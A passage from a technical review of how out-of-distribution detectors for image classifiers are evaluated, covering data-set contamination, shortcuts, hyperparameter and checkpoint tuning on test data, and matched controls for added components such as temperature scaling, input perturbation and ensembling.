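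Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a similar dependence at a larger scale. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised the softmax score's average AUROC over six OOD sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. With ImageNet as the ID data, the advantage mostly disappeared. Using the maximum logit, a normally trained ResNet-50 separated ImageNet from a difficult set of new classes with an AUROC of 75.1%. Outlier exposure gave 75.6% when the outliers were scene photographs and 72.6% when they came from YFCC15M, a large general photo collection. Detection got worse as the distance in feature space between the outlier set and the OOD test set grew.

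A comparison that includes outlier exposure needs at least one OOD test set that the outliers do not resemble. Otherwise, a large gain may only mean that the outliers were similar to the test data.

### Splitting one data set, or borrowing others

Open-set papers usually divide the classes of one data set into known and unknown (a class split), while OOD papers usually take the unknown classes from another data set (a cross-dataset test).

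A class split controls for the source of the pictures. Pictures of known and unknown classes have the same resolution and processing, and the same people collected them, so a detector can use little except the class to tell them apart. However, the classification problem is smaller, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that learns six classes is a poor stand-in for one that learns a thousand. Each split also needs its own trained network, which rules out published models. The result also depends on which classes are unknown, and a later section discusses how much this matters.

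A cross-dataset test can evaluate one network on any number of OOD sets, but the images differ in more than class. A photograph of a house number also differs from a CIFAR-10 picture in its colours, edges, framing and compression. A detector that responds only to the image statistics can get a high AUROC without detecting that the class is new.

Wang and colleagues looked for this difference inside a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, recording the largest activation in each of its four blocks of layers. In the early blocks, the six held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced nearly the same activations as test images from the four training classes, and they diverged only later. House numbers already produced very different activations in the early blocks, which mostly respond to edges and textures. Some data sets that stood out early, including house numbers, looked more like ID data in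 the later blocks. A detector that reads several layers could therefore do well on house numbers for a reason unrelated to classes.

The choice of design can also change which method looks better. In the same study, GODIN, a variant of ODIN that needs no OOD examples, had an average AUROC of 97.2% on six borrowed data sets, against 93.4% for maximum softmax probability. When CIFAR-10 was split into six known and four unknown classes, GODIN scored 90.2% and softmax 91.8%. Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between results on the two kinds of test across all their methods, so the designs usually agree on which methods are good, though they can disagree about a particular pair.

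A compromise is to use OOD data from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so using CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data keeps the image statistics similar without shrinking the ID classification task. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that ImageNet's thousand classes come from.

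Wang and colleagues also measured the two kinds of shift separately. They tested an ImageNet network on paintings, sketches and other renditions of its training classes, then on photographs of new classes. The maximum logit separated the renditions from ordinary ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 86.7%. For the new classes it reached 80.3% on an easy set and 75.1% on a hard one. So for this network a change of style was easier to detect than a change of class, and an ordinary cross-dataset test mixes the two in unknown proportions.

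#### Full-spectrum evaluation

One way to detect reliance on style is the full-spectrum test, which counts altered pictures of familiar classes as ID. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added a sample of 10,000 corrupted images, spread over 15 types of corruption and five levels of severity, along with artistic renditions and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the same classes. A detector that reacts to style will raise false alarms on these pictures.

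Most detectors lost more than 10% of their near-OOD AUROC between the standard test and the full-spectrum test, which used the same OOD images. Maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, while MOS, a training method that groups classes into a two-level hierarchy, fell only from 72.9% to 66.2%. MOS therefore scored below softmax on the standard test and above it on the full-spectrum test.

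Not all of the drop is a failure of the detectors. The ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the ordinary ID test pictures correctly, but only 54.4% of the enlarged ID set. It got many of the added pictures wrong, and a warning about those might help someone relying on the classifier. Wang and colleagues propose a metric that allows for this, outlier-aware accuracy. It counts an accepted picture as correct if the classifier names its class correctly, and a rejected picture as correct if the classifier would have got it wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, this gave 0.661 for maximum softmax probability and 0.658 for the maximum logit on a normally trained network. The maximum logit had been clearly better at spotting images altered in style (an average AUROC of 77.3% against 72.6%), but this did not lead to better decisions about which pictures to trust.

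### Familiar objects in the OOD test sets

A comparison can use identical splits for every method and still rely on flawed data. The best documented flaw is that OOD test sets for ImageNet contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of a dozen popular sets and counted those that showed an ID object, ignoring unclear cases.

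| OOD test set | Share that showed an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this overlap came from careless matching of labels. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Other cases can't be spotted from the labels alone. In some pictures of the texture "striped", the stripes belong to a zebra, and zebra is an ImageNet class.

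By a rough calculation, the hidden ID pictures in SSB-hard would limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 79%. Suppose the detector gives them the same range of scores as ordinary ID pictures. The 58.4% of SSB-hard pictures that really are OOD would always score as more OOD than an ordinary ID picture, and the remaining 41.6% would do so half the time, giving 58.4 + 20.8. No detector could do better without scoring the hidden ID pictures as more OOD than ordinary ones. SSB-hard is nonetheless one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, with the same weight in the average as the much cleaner set described below.

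Contamination affects a comparison because it doesn't lower every detector's result equally. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, but this counted as a mistake because the picture was labelled OOD. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection.

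They also tested two detectors on a vision transformer before and after removing the contaminated pictures from their samples. On Species, FPR95 (with ID as positive) fell by 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The cleaned samples were small, at most a few hundred pictures each, but Mahalanobis distance gained more on all four data sets tested, so contamination had made it look worse relative to softmax than it was.

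They responded with NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a dataset of 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three researchers inspected every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five predictions shown beside it to help them remember the thousand ImageNet classes. They removed any image in which an ID object was even partly visible, along with every doubtful case.

This standard is strict, and not everyone would choose it. One of their examples shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. Someone who wants to detect unknown animals would want that picture flagged despite the oranges. The hayfields are errors under any convention, but part of the contamination in the table depends on the rule that a single object from an ImageNet class makes the whole picture ID.

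ID test sets can also contain OOD images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for such images in ImageNet's validation set, which most benchmarks use as ID test data. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without a class. Annotators agreed that 655 of these showed something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 belonged to a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

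The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set, so they will barely change an AUROC. They are more useful as an OOD test set, because they went through the same collection process as the ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that NINCO and similar sets take their images from elsewhere, so those images may differ in style as well as class. The new set is very hard. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on eight supervised networks, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images as familiar when it accepted 95% of the ID images. The shared source may explain part of that difficulty, but so may the way the images were selected. A human checker had once wrongly accepted an ImageNet label for each of them, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class.

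### Unknown classes that the network already knows

Pretraining can also expose a network to the OOD classes, even when the ID training set and the OOD test set are kept separate. Many ImageNet classifiers start from weights trained on ImageNet-21K labels. Five of the eight supervised networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues used did so, and only a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's thousand classes alone. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so these networks may already have been trained to recognize them. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a CIFAR-10 classifier starts from ImageNet weights and is tested on Tiny ImageNet, because all of Tiny ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet.

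Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on larger data sets generally helps OOD detection, especially for feature-based detectors. One explanation is that broad training produces richer features. Another is that the network keeps classes from pretraining in a separate region of its feature space, where a distance-based score can easily detect them. Telling these explanations apart would require pretraining a second network on the same data with the OOD test classes removed. Without that control, a result such as "Mahalanobis distance beats softmax on a pretrained transformer" could hold only for classes in the transformer's pretraining data.

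Broad pretraining does not make the problem trivial, though. Li and colleagues took a very large vision transformer, pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, and trained a linear classifier on its features to separate ImageNet from a set of new classes. This is a kind of cheating, since the classifier learns from the OOD data it has to detect. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%.

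The simplest precaution is to include at least one network trained from scratch on the ID data alone. OpenOOD v1.5 does this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. If the comparison requires a pretrained network, the description of the split should include its pretraining data.

### Shortcuts in how the test data were made

Detectors can recognise some OOD sets by how the images were prepared. ODIN's original paper used two resized sets, one of scene photographs and one of Tiny ImageNet pictures, that have visible resizing artefacts. Zhang and colleagues excluded both sets, but noted in 2023 that PyTorch-OOD, a software library for OOD evaluation, still included them. Testing every detector on identical sets doesn't solve this problem, because some detectors are better able to use the artefacts as a shortcut. Resizing ID and OOD pictures with the same code removes this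 particular shortcut.

A test set can also be biased against one of the detectors being compared. The 2,000 images in ImageNet-O were selected because a ResNet-50 was confident but wrong on them, so comparing maximum softmax probability with Mahalanobis distance on that set puts softmax at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues also object to a 2023 benchmark by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, which sorts ImageNet-21K images into levels of difficulty using the scores of the detector under test. At the hardest level, softmax and ASH are therefore tested on different images.

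A detector can also use time as a shortcut. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained program has to land. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault, such as a stuck engine or a noisy sensor, begins at step 166. The detector scores every step. The obvious test compares the scores after the fault begins with those before it. On that test, a detector based on Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast similar stretches of movement drift apart, reached an average AUROC of 90.1% over nine kinds of fault.

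But later steps differ from earlier ones even when nothing goes wrong. When the Lyapunov detector was tested on flights with no fault, with every step from 166 onwards labelled anomalous, its AUROC was still 81.2%, so it was mostly distinguishing late steps from early ones.

The benchmark's main results therefore compare each score after a fault only with scores from the same steps of a fault-free flight that started from the same random seed. With this matching, the Lyapunov detector fell to 53.9%, close to chance. The top detector in the matched ranking fell only from 93.5% to 87.4%. It compares each movement with the predictions of several learned models of the spacecraft.

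The bias worked against at least one detector, which estimates how common each state was in normal flights. Its AUROC on the fault-free runs was 37.6%, so its scores tended to fall as a flight went on. For this detector, comparing scores from before and after a fault would have made real faults look harder to detect than they were.

Even when the times are matched, a fault that acts during the flight makes the program respond, and the spacecraft ends up in positions that the fault-free flight never reached. A detector may then be triggered by the unusual position rather than by the fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* deliberately counts the change in position as part of the fault's effect, which is reasonable for an alarm but makes it harder to tell which of the two triggered the detector.

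## How can detectors be tuned without favouring one family?

Even on clean, identical splits, a comparison can favour detectors with more settings to adjust. Maximum softmax probability has none, so tuning cannot improve its result. ODIN has two, and the layered version of Mahalanobis distance has a weight for every layer plus the size of an input perturbation. Researchers usually choose these values using some OOD data, so the result depends partly on which data they used.

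The families also differ in how much computing time each new setting takes. Testing another temperature, or another k for nearest neighbours, only requires recomputing scores for an existing network, while testing another dropout rate or ensemble training recipe requires training new networks. With the same computing time, a researcher can test hundreds of settings for a classifier-based or feature-based detector and perhaps a handful for an uncertainty-based one.

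### Settings chosen on the test sets

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and nudge separately for each OOD set, using images held out from that set. This kept the settings from being fitted to the test images themselves, but they were still tailored to each OOD set. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best nudge was 0.0038 for cropped scene photographs and 0.0018 for resized ones, and the best temperature was 1000 for photographs and 1 for random noise. The reported ODIN results therefore come from several differently configured detectors. Such tuning is impossible in deployment, where the kind of unfamiliar image is not known in advance.

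Liang and colleagues tested whether the choice of tuning set mattered by tuning on one OOD set and testing on another, and concluded that it appeared unimportant. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results. After tuning on the seventh, a set of cropped scene photographs, ODIN misclassified 14.9% of the resized Tiny ImageNet images as in-distribution, compared with 7.5% for the other six. Maximum softmax probability misclassified 40.7%, so ODIN did much better either way. In a closer comparison, doubling one detector's error rate could change which detector ranks first.

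Lee and colleagues objected to ODIN's procedure because OOD examples are often unavailable before deployment, and reported that their own detector kept its performance when they tuned it on in-distribution data alone. However, the full version of their detector has more parameters to tune than ODIN because it needs a weight for every layer, and it fits separate weights for each OOD set when the validation examples include OOD images. Its lead over ODIN in the house-number experiment may therefore come from using the features, from fitting more parameters to the validation data, or from both.

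### Fitting on one outlier set and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed OD-test, which uses three data sets instead of two: one for in-distribution inputs, one for tuning outliers and one for test outliers. For a CIFAR-10 model, one could choose a detector's settings and threshold using pictures of clothes, then test it on handwritten digits. They repeated this for all 308 compatible combinations and averaged the accuracy. They compared the results with an ordinary evaluation on 46 pairs of data sets, in which the tuning and test outliers came from the same source.

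The problem was worst for a network trained directly to separate the familiar data from a single outlier set. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third data set, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers lost the most accuracy. ODIN, which has only a few settings, did best on the larger and more varied images, though its average accuracy stayed below 80%.

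Some of the drop comes from the threshold. OD-test measures accuracy at a threshold that each method also sets on the tuning outliers, so a detector can lose accuracy because that threshold no longer fits, even if it still ranks inputs well. AUROC would not reflect that loss. This test suits someone who has to deploy a detector with a fixed threshold, but it does not isolate the effect of tuning on the score itself.

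### Tuning without any OOD data

OD-test does not specify which outlier set to tune on. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark and measured FPR95 on each test set. The results on a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors changed, so researchers who follow the same rules but tune on different sets could disagree about which detector is best.

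Mondal and colleagues propose tuning detectors on held-out training classes. For CIFAR-10, one could set aside bird and cat, train a new network on the other eight classes, and find the detector settings that best separate birds and cats from the rest. One then repeats this with other randomly chosen classes and applies the settings that do best on average to the original ten-class network. The number of classes to set aside must also be chosen. Setting aside too few gives little information about what unfamiliar classes look like, while setting aside too many produces a network that no longer resembles the original. They tried one to five classes with ten random draws each, which meant training 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10.

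They compared holding out classes with two substitutes for OOD data that need less computation. One is random noise, and the other is familiar pictures with tiny pixel changes designed to mislead the classifier. Holding out classes helped most for detectors with several settings. VRA, which has three, weakens small activations, strengthens medium ones and caps large ones. PLF, which has seven, reshapes the activations in a more general way. Holding out classes gave each of these detectors its highest AUROC in ten of the twelve CIFAR test results. Across fifteen ImageNet results from three networks, it was best in twelve for PLF, seven for VRA and none for ASH, which has one setting.

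One reason may be that a detector with a single setting can't be tuned very badly, whatever data is used. The PLF has seven settings, enough to fit random noise, which doesn't resemble the inputs it will later receive.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their tuning with the OpenOOD validation sets and called the results generally comparable. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, holding out classes raised PLF's near-OOD AUROC from 76.8% to 78.1% but lowered its far-OOD AUROC from 95.3% to 91.9%. VRA lost 2.5 points on near-OOD data and 3.0 on far-OOD data. Losses of that size may be acceptable to someone who has no OOD data, but they are too large to ignore in a comparison, so a benchmark should tune every detector the same way.

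*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes AutoFOLD, a procedure that avoids the extra training. It creates artificial OOD examples by masking the logits of in-distribution images, and uses them to choose the detector's single exponent.

### How much of a tuned gain survives on a new data set?

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of a detector's gain from tuning disappears when the OOD data come from a new source. They used 11 public ImageNet networks with five OOD sets, and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100 with six OOD sets.

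They cut the familiar validation pictures into halves A and B, and cut each OOD set t into halves tₐ and t_b. Every test uses B and t_b. Two protocols differ only in the OOD data that the detector may use for fitting:

- In the within-dataset protocol, the detector fits on A and tₐ, so it sees other pictures from the OOD set on which it will be tested. Its AUROC is w(t).
- In the leave-one-dataset-out protocol, the detector fits on A and the fitting halves of all the other OOD sets, so it sees nothing from the test source. Its AUROC is h(t).

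The inflation is the average of w(t) − h(t) over the OOD sets. It measures how much a detector gains from being fitted on other images from the same OOD set. Memorising images does not contribute, because neither protocol tests on an image used for fitting.

Lee and Kang started from VarRatio, a score with nothing to tune. It is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest class mean minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances to all the class means. They then fitted increasingly flexible detectors. One combines the nearest distance and the variance using a single constant. Others combine 13 summary numbers, including the nearest distance, the energy and the gap between the top two logits. The most flexible linear detector has one weight per feature, so several hundred to about two thousand weights, depending on the network. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

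| Detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, left out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on OpenOOD's validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, chosen on the test source | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 summary numbers, linear fit | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
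| 13 summary numbers, small neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| All features, linear fit | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

In the row for OpenOOD's validation set, the "within" columns use a single constant, chosen on that set, for every test set.

Under the usual protocol, the linear fit on all features looks almost perfect on ImageNet and beats VarRatio by 9.78 points, but the gain falls to 2.52 points when the test source is new. On CIFAR-100, its gain of 13.67 points under the usual protocol becomes a loss of 6.14 points on a new source, so a detector with nothing fitted would have been the better choice.

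The difference is larger still when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The ImageNet version then accepted 5.0% of the OOD pictures under the usual protocol and 35.3% when the source was new. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.2% and 79.8%.

#### Why the gain disappears

Lee and Kang found that the number of fitted parameters had little effect on the inflation, whereas ordinary overfitting would grow with that number. On ImageNet, when they raised the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 and kept the same 13 summary numbers as input, the inflation rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points. When they kept 13 parameters but replaced the summary numbers with 13 random combinations of the features, it rose to 10.92 points.

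It matters more whether the input reveals which class a picture resembles, as a feature vector does. If the texture photographs in one OOD set mostly lie near a few ImageNet classes, a linear fit can learn to flag anything near those classes. It will then flag new photographs from that collection but not, for example, an unfamiliar plant.

Lee and Kang tested this explanation by running the same kind of linear fit on the distances to all the class means, once in their original order and once sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.33 points with the original order and 3.11 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83. Inflation was higher with the original order on all 17 networks.

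For a linear score, the size of the effect has a simple formula. Let Δₜ be the shift in the average input (here, whatever numbers the detector reads) from the familiar data to OOD set t, and let θₜ be the angle between Δₜ and the average shift of the other OOD sets. Then

separation within − separation left out = ‖Δₜ‖ · (1 − cos θₜ)

Separation here means the distance between the average scores of familiar and OOD pictures, in units of the scores' standard deviation. If all the OOD sets shift the input in the same direction, cos θₜ is 1 and there is no inflation. On ImageNet, the 13 summary numbers had an average shift of length 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, which gives a predicted inflation of roughly 1.61 × (1 − 0.891) = 0.18. The 13 random feature combinations had a shorter average shift, 0.55, but its direction matched the other OOD sets less closely, with an average cosine of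 0.403. Their predicted inflation was therefore larger, at roughly 0.55 × (1 − 0.403) = 0.33. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. The formula needs only the data used for fitting, so a researcher could use it as a warning before running any held-out test.

Adding more OOD sets to the fitting data reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. With the unsorted list of distances on ImageNet, the inflation fell from 13.65 points with one fitting set to 8.33 with four. It was still falling at four, so a much larger collection might reduce it further.

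#### One constant on a validation set

Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set caused no inflation on average (−0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100). This is reassuring for the many published detectors that have only one setting and use those sets. However, the validation images come from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, so they share a source with one of the five ImageNet test sets and one of the six CIFAR-100 test sets. Any advantage this gave was too small to show in the average.

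The constant also made little difference to AUROC, raising it by 0.27 points over VarRatio on ImageNet and lowering it by 0.10 on CIFAR-100, so there was little gain to lose on a new data set. The result supports tuning a single constant on a separate validation set, but doesn't establish that every detector with one setting would transfer as well. Lee and Kang also tried choosing the constant by holding out training classes, as Mondal and colleagues do. On CIFAR-100 this performed worse than VarRatio, and the chosen value varied about tenfold depending on which classes they left out.

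#### What this means for feature-based detectors

A detector can learn to recognise a particular OOD set if many of its weights are fitted to OOD examples. Feature-based detectors are the most at risk because features carry so much information about which class an image resembles. A softmax score with one or two settings can adapt only a little. Plain Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem despite its many parameters, because it estimates its class means and large covariance matrix only from the in-distribution training data.

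The usual protocol therefore favours learned feature combinations over simple scores, as the linear fit on CIFAR-100 showed.

The layer-weighted detector of Lee and colleagues falls between the fit on 13 summary numbers and the fit on all features. It is closer to the first, because it combines one nearest-class distance per layer and none of those distances identifies the nearest class. Its inflation might therefore be a few points. But it could be larger, because early layers respond strongly to image style, which differs between data sets, and Lee and Kang's 13 numbers did not include early layers. Only a leave-one-dataset-out test of the detector would show how large the inflation is.

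### Choosing when to stop training

Researchers can use test data to choose a training checkpoint as well as a detector's settings. A detector may do better at some checkpoints than at others, so choosing the one with the highest test AUROC raises the reported result even if the method stays the same.

In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) measured this effect for detectors of unusual graphs, which are networks of nodes and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. These detectors train only on normal graphs, but Lu and Yan found that the shared code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark of 12 detectors, kept the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the labelled test set. The UB-GOLD paper disclosed that other settings were tuned on test data and called its results upper bounds, but it did not mention the checkpoints. Eight of the 14 other code bases they examined also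 used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

They then applied different checkpoint rules to the same training runs. Averaged over the 12 detectors and nine data sets, choosing the checkpoint by test labels gave an AUROC 5.12 points higher than using the final checkpoint, and 4.13 points higher than using the one with the lowest average anomaly score on held-out normal graphs, a rule that needs no labelled anomalies. When the anomalies came from a different data set, which is closer to OOD detection, the gain over the final checkpoint rose to 9.84 points.

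Part of the gain from choosing the best-scoring checkpoint comes from chance. AUROC on a finite test set fluctuates between checkpoints, so the highest of many values is usually an overestimate. When Lu and Yan shuffled the test labels, so that no checkpoint could really be better than another, the best-scoring one still beat the final one by up to 3.80 points on average. They also chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measured AUROC on the other half, which gained 2.86 points over the final checkpoint. Choosing and measuring on the same half gained 6.50 points, so a little over half of that gain came from reusing the same graphs. The rest reflects better checkpoints, but finding them still required labelled anomalies.

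The rule did not affect every detector equally. The table shows the average AUROC of four leading detectors under three procedures.

| Detector | Default settings, checkpoint chosen on normal graphs | Test-tuned settings, checkpoint chosen on normal graphs | Test-tuned settings, checkpoint chosen by test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | 69.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| CVTGAD | 66.5 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| OCGTL | 60.1 | 68.8 | 72.1 |
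| GOOD-D | 66.8 | 67.6 | 72.3 |

SIGNET ranks first under both procedures that choose the checkpoint on normal graphs, and CVTGAD ranks first under the one that uses test labels. OCGTL ranks last with default settings. With tuned settings, it ranks ahead of GOOD-D when the checkpoint is chosen on normal graphs and slightly behind when it is chosen using test labels.

These effects may differ in size for image classifiers, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing (2020)* describes a similar practice in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. A popular benchmark had no official validation set, so many researchers used its test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Simple baselines, one of which drew its answers at random, beat the best published methods on some types of question.

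Checkpoint selection is most unfair when each OOD detector trains its own network. An ensemble or an outlier-exposure method can then use its own best checkpoint, while the post-hoc scores must share one. A shared checkpoint can also be unfair if someone picked it because one detector did well on it. Using the final epoch for every network, or the epoch with the best accuracy on the in-distribution validation set, avoids both problems.

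### A fair rule for tuning

A fair comparison gives every detector the same validation data and the same maximum number of trials, where a trial evaluates one complete setting on that data. A detector with no settings uses one trial and needs no compensation for the rest. The limit stops a researcher from trying 210 combinations for a favoured method and three for its rivals.

Full grids make fair tuning difficult because the number of trials grows quickly with the number of settings. Trying three values for each of PLF's seven settings would take 2,187 trials. It is simpler to allow, say, 50 trials per detector and sample them at random from ranges fixed in advance. The ranges should be published too, since a badly chosen range can severely hurt a detector's performance, just as too few trials can.

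Methods given the same number of tuning trials can use very different amounts of computing time. If every trial for an ensemble of five required new training, 50 trials would mean training 250 networks. A workable compromise is to choose the training recipe once, by ID validation accuracy, and use the trials only for settings that can be changed after training. The comparison should also state how much computing time each method used. Choosing among several scores, such as mutual information and predictive entropy, is also tuning and has to use the validation data.

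Each detector should then keep one setting for all the OOD test sets. This rules out ODIN's original procedure, but the setting can still differ between networks. Lee and Kang compared two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training recipe, and the best value of the constant that weighs variance against distance was 0.0761 for one and 0.0073 for the other. Using the first network's constant on the second would have penalised the method for a difference in the scale of the distances. Tuning again for each network is legitimate as long as it doesn't use the test data.

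A detector that fits more than one or two numbers to OOD data also needs a leave-one-dataset-out result. Lee and Kang's experiment suggests that an ordinary validation set is enough for a single constant, but the inflation they measured grew with nearly every step beyond that.

A comparison should also report results with default settings beside the tuned ones. The gap between them shows how much a method depends on tuning (8.7 points for OCGTL), and the default result is the relevant one for a user who has no OOD data. Defaults can still favour a method, because its author may have tuned them on the same popular benchmarks, a possibility that Lu and Yan acknowledge for their own default runs.

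Results tuned on test data can still be useful if they are labelled as such, and Lu and Yan recommend marking them as upper bounds. Lee and Kang gave four competing detectors, including nearest neighbours, ViM and ReAct, the settings that worked best on the test sets. VarRatio still had the highest average AUROC on both benchmarks, with 89.1% against 86.0% for the best of the four on ImageNet and 80.7% against 79.4% on CIFAR-100. Tuning on the test data could only have helped the other four, so it cannot explain VarRatio's lead.

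## How should versions of a method with and without an added component be compared?

Many published gains come from adding a component to a detector rather than from tuning its settings. The component might be a small change to the input pixels, a cap on the activations or a set of outlier images in training. Measuring its contribution requires a matched control, a version of the method that lacks the component but is otherwise identical, including in its training recipe, data, score and limit on tuning trials.

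The control matters for ODIN because ODIN adds two components to maximum softmax probability, temperature scaling and a small change to the input pixels. Comparing ODIN with plain softmax measures their combined effect. Zhang and colleagues also report temperature scaling as a separate detector, so we can roughly separate the two effects. Each cell gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent.

| ID data | Softmax | Softmax with temperature | ODIN |
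|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 88.09 / 90.97 | 82.87 / 87.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.90 / 78.74 | 79.90 / 79.28 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 80.27 / 91.71 |
| ImageNet | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.14 / 87.56 | 74.75 / 89.47 |

The temperature helped in all eight cases, though often only slightly. Adding the nudge lowered near-OOD AUROC on every data set and raised far-OOD AUROC on three of the four. On ImageNet far-OOD, ODIN beat softmax by 4.2 points, and a little over half of that came from the temperature. The split is approximate because the two detectors may use different temperatures. Comparing ODIN with and without the nudge at the same temperature would isolate the nudge's effect.

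### Eight common switches

The table lists the components that papers most often switch on, with the matched control for each and whatever else changes.

| Switch | Matched control | Extra information | Extra compute | ID accuracy | Settings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Same recipe and score, no outliers | Auxiliary OOD images | More training | Usually a little lower | Weight of the outlier loss, choice of outliers |
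| Input perturbation | Same score and temperature, nudge of zero | None | One backward and one more forward pass | Same | Size of nudge |
| Temperature scaling | Same network, T = 1 | Validation data to choose T | Almost none | Same | T |
| Activation clipping | Same score, no cap | Typical activation sizes | Almost none | Same | Level of the cap |
| Several layers | Same distance, last layer only | Training statistics for each layer, often OOD data for the weights | More storage and arithmetic | Same | Layers and their weights |
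| Dropout at test time | Same dropout-trained network, dropout off | None | Up to M passes | Can change | M |
| Ensembling | Members scored singly, and softmax on their average | None | M training runs, M passes | Can change | M |
| Stronger augmentation | Same recipe and length, standard augmentation | Which changes to a picture leave its class alone | Varies | Up or down | Kind and strength |

Accuracy stays the same in four rows because the classifier can still predict the class from the original image and features, and only the detector uses the altered ones. Dividing all the logits by the same temperature doesn't change which is largest. The other four components can change the predictions, and outlier exposure, ensembling and augmentation require new training.

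Even a component that is easy to turn on or off can help in one setting and hurt in another. ReAct is usually compared with the energy score without the activation cap. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the cap raised far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 89.47% to 93.67% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.21% to 90.42%. Adding layers to Mahalanobis distance hurt performance in all eight of their comparisons, reducing near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 84.20% to 60.43%. Extra layers had helped Lee and colleagues detect images of house numbers, but they had fitted the layer weights to that OOD set.

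#### Dropout and ensembles

Comparing Monte Carlo dropout with a network trained without dropout mixes two effects, because dropout also changes what the network learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained without dropout gets an AUROC of 88.0%, a dropout-trained network gets 89.0% with dropout off, and the same network gets 89.2% when we average 20 passes with dropout on. Only 0.2 points of the 1.2-point gain come from sampling several predictions. The remaining point comes from the training and requires no extra computation at test time.

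The two versions also need a score that works for both. With dropout off, every pass gives the same prediction, so the mutual information is zero for every picture and the AUROC is 50%. Predictive entropy and maximum softmax probability work with dropout on or off, so either can be used to measure how much sampling helps. Comparing mutual information with them on the same 20 passes then shows whether measuring disagreement adds anything.

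Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They trained a final layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. One version used the single most probable set of weights, and the other averaged predictions over a distribution of plausible weights. As they added training data, this distribution narrowed and the averaged version got worse at detection, approaching the single-weight version. A gain from an uncertainty component measured on a small training set may therefore not carry over to a larger one.

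An ensemble should be compared both with softmax on its averaged probabilities and with the average result of its members, each scored alone. The second comparison shows what the extra networks add. Comparing one ensemble with only one network is a weak test, because both results vary randomly between training runs.

### Outlier exposure

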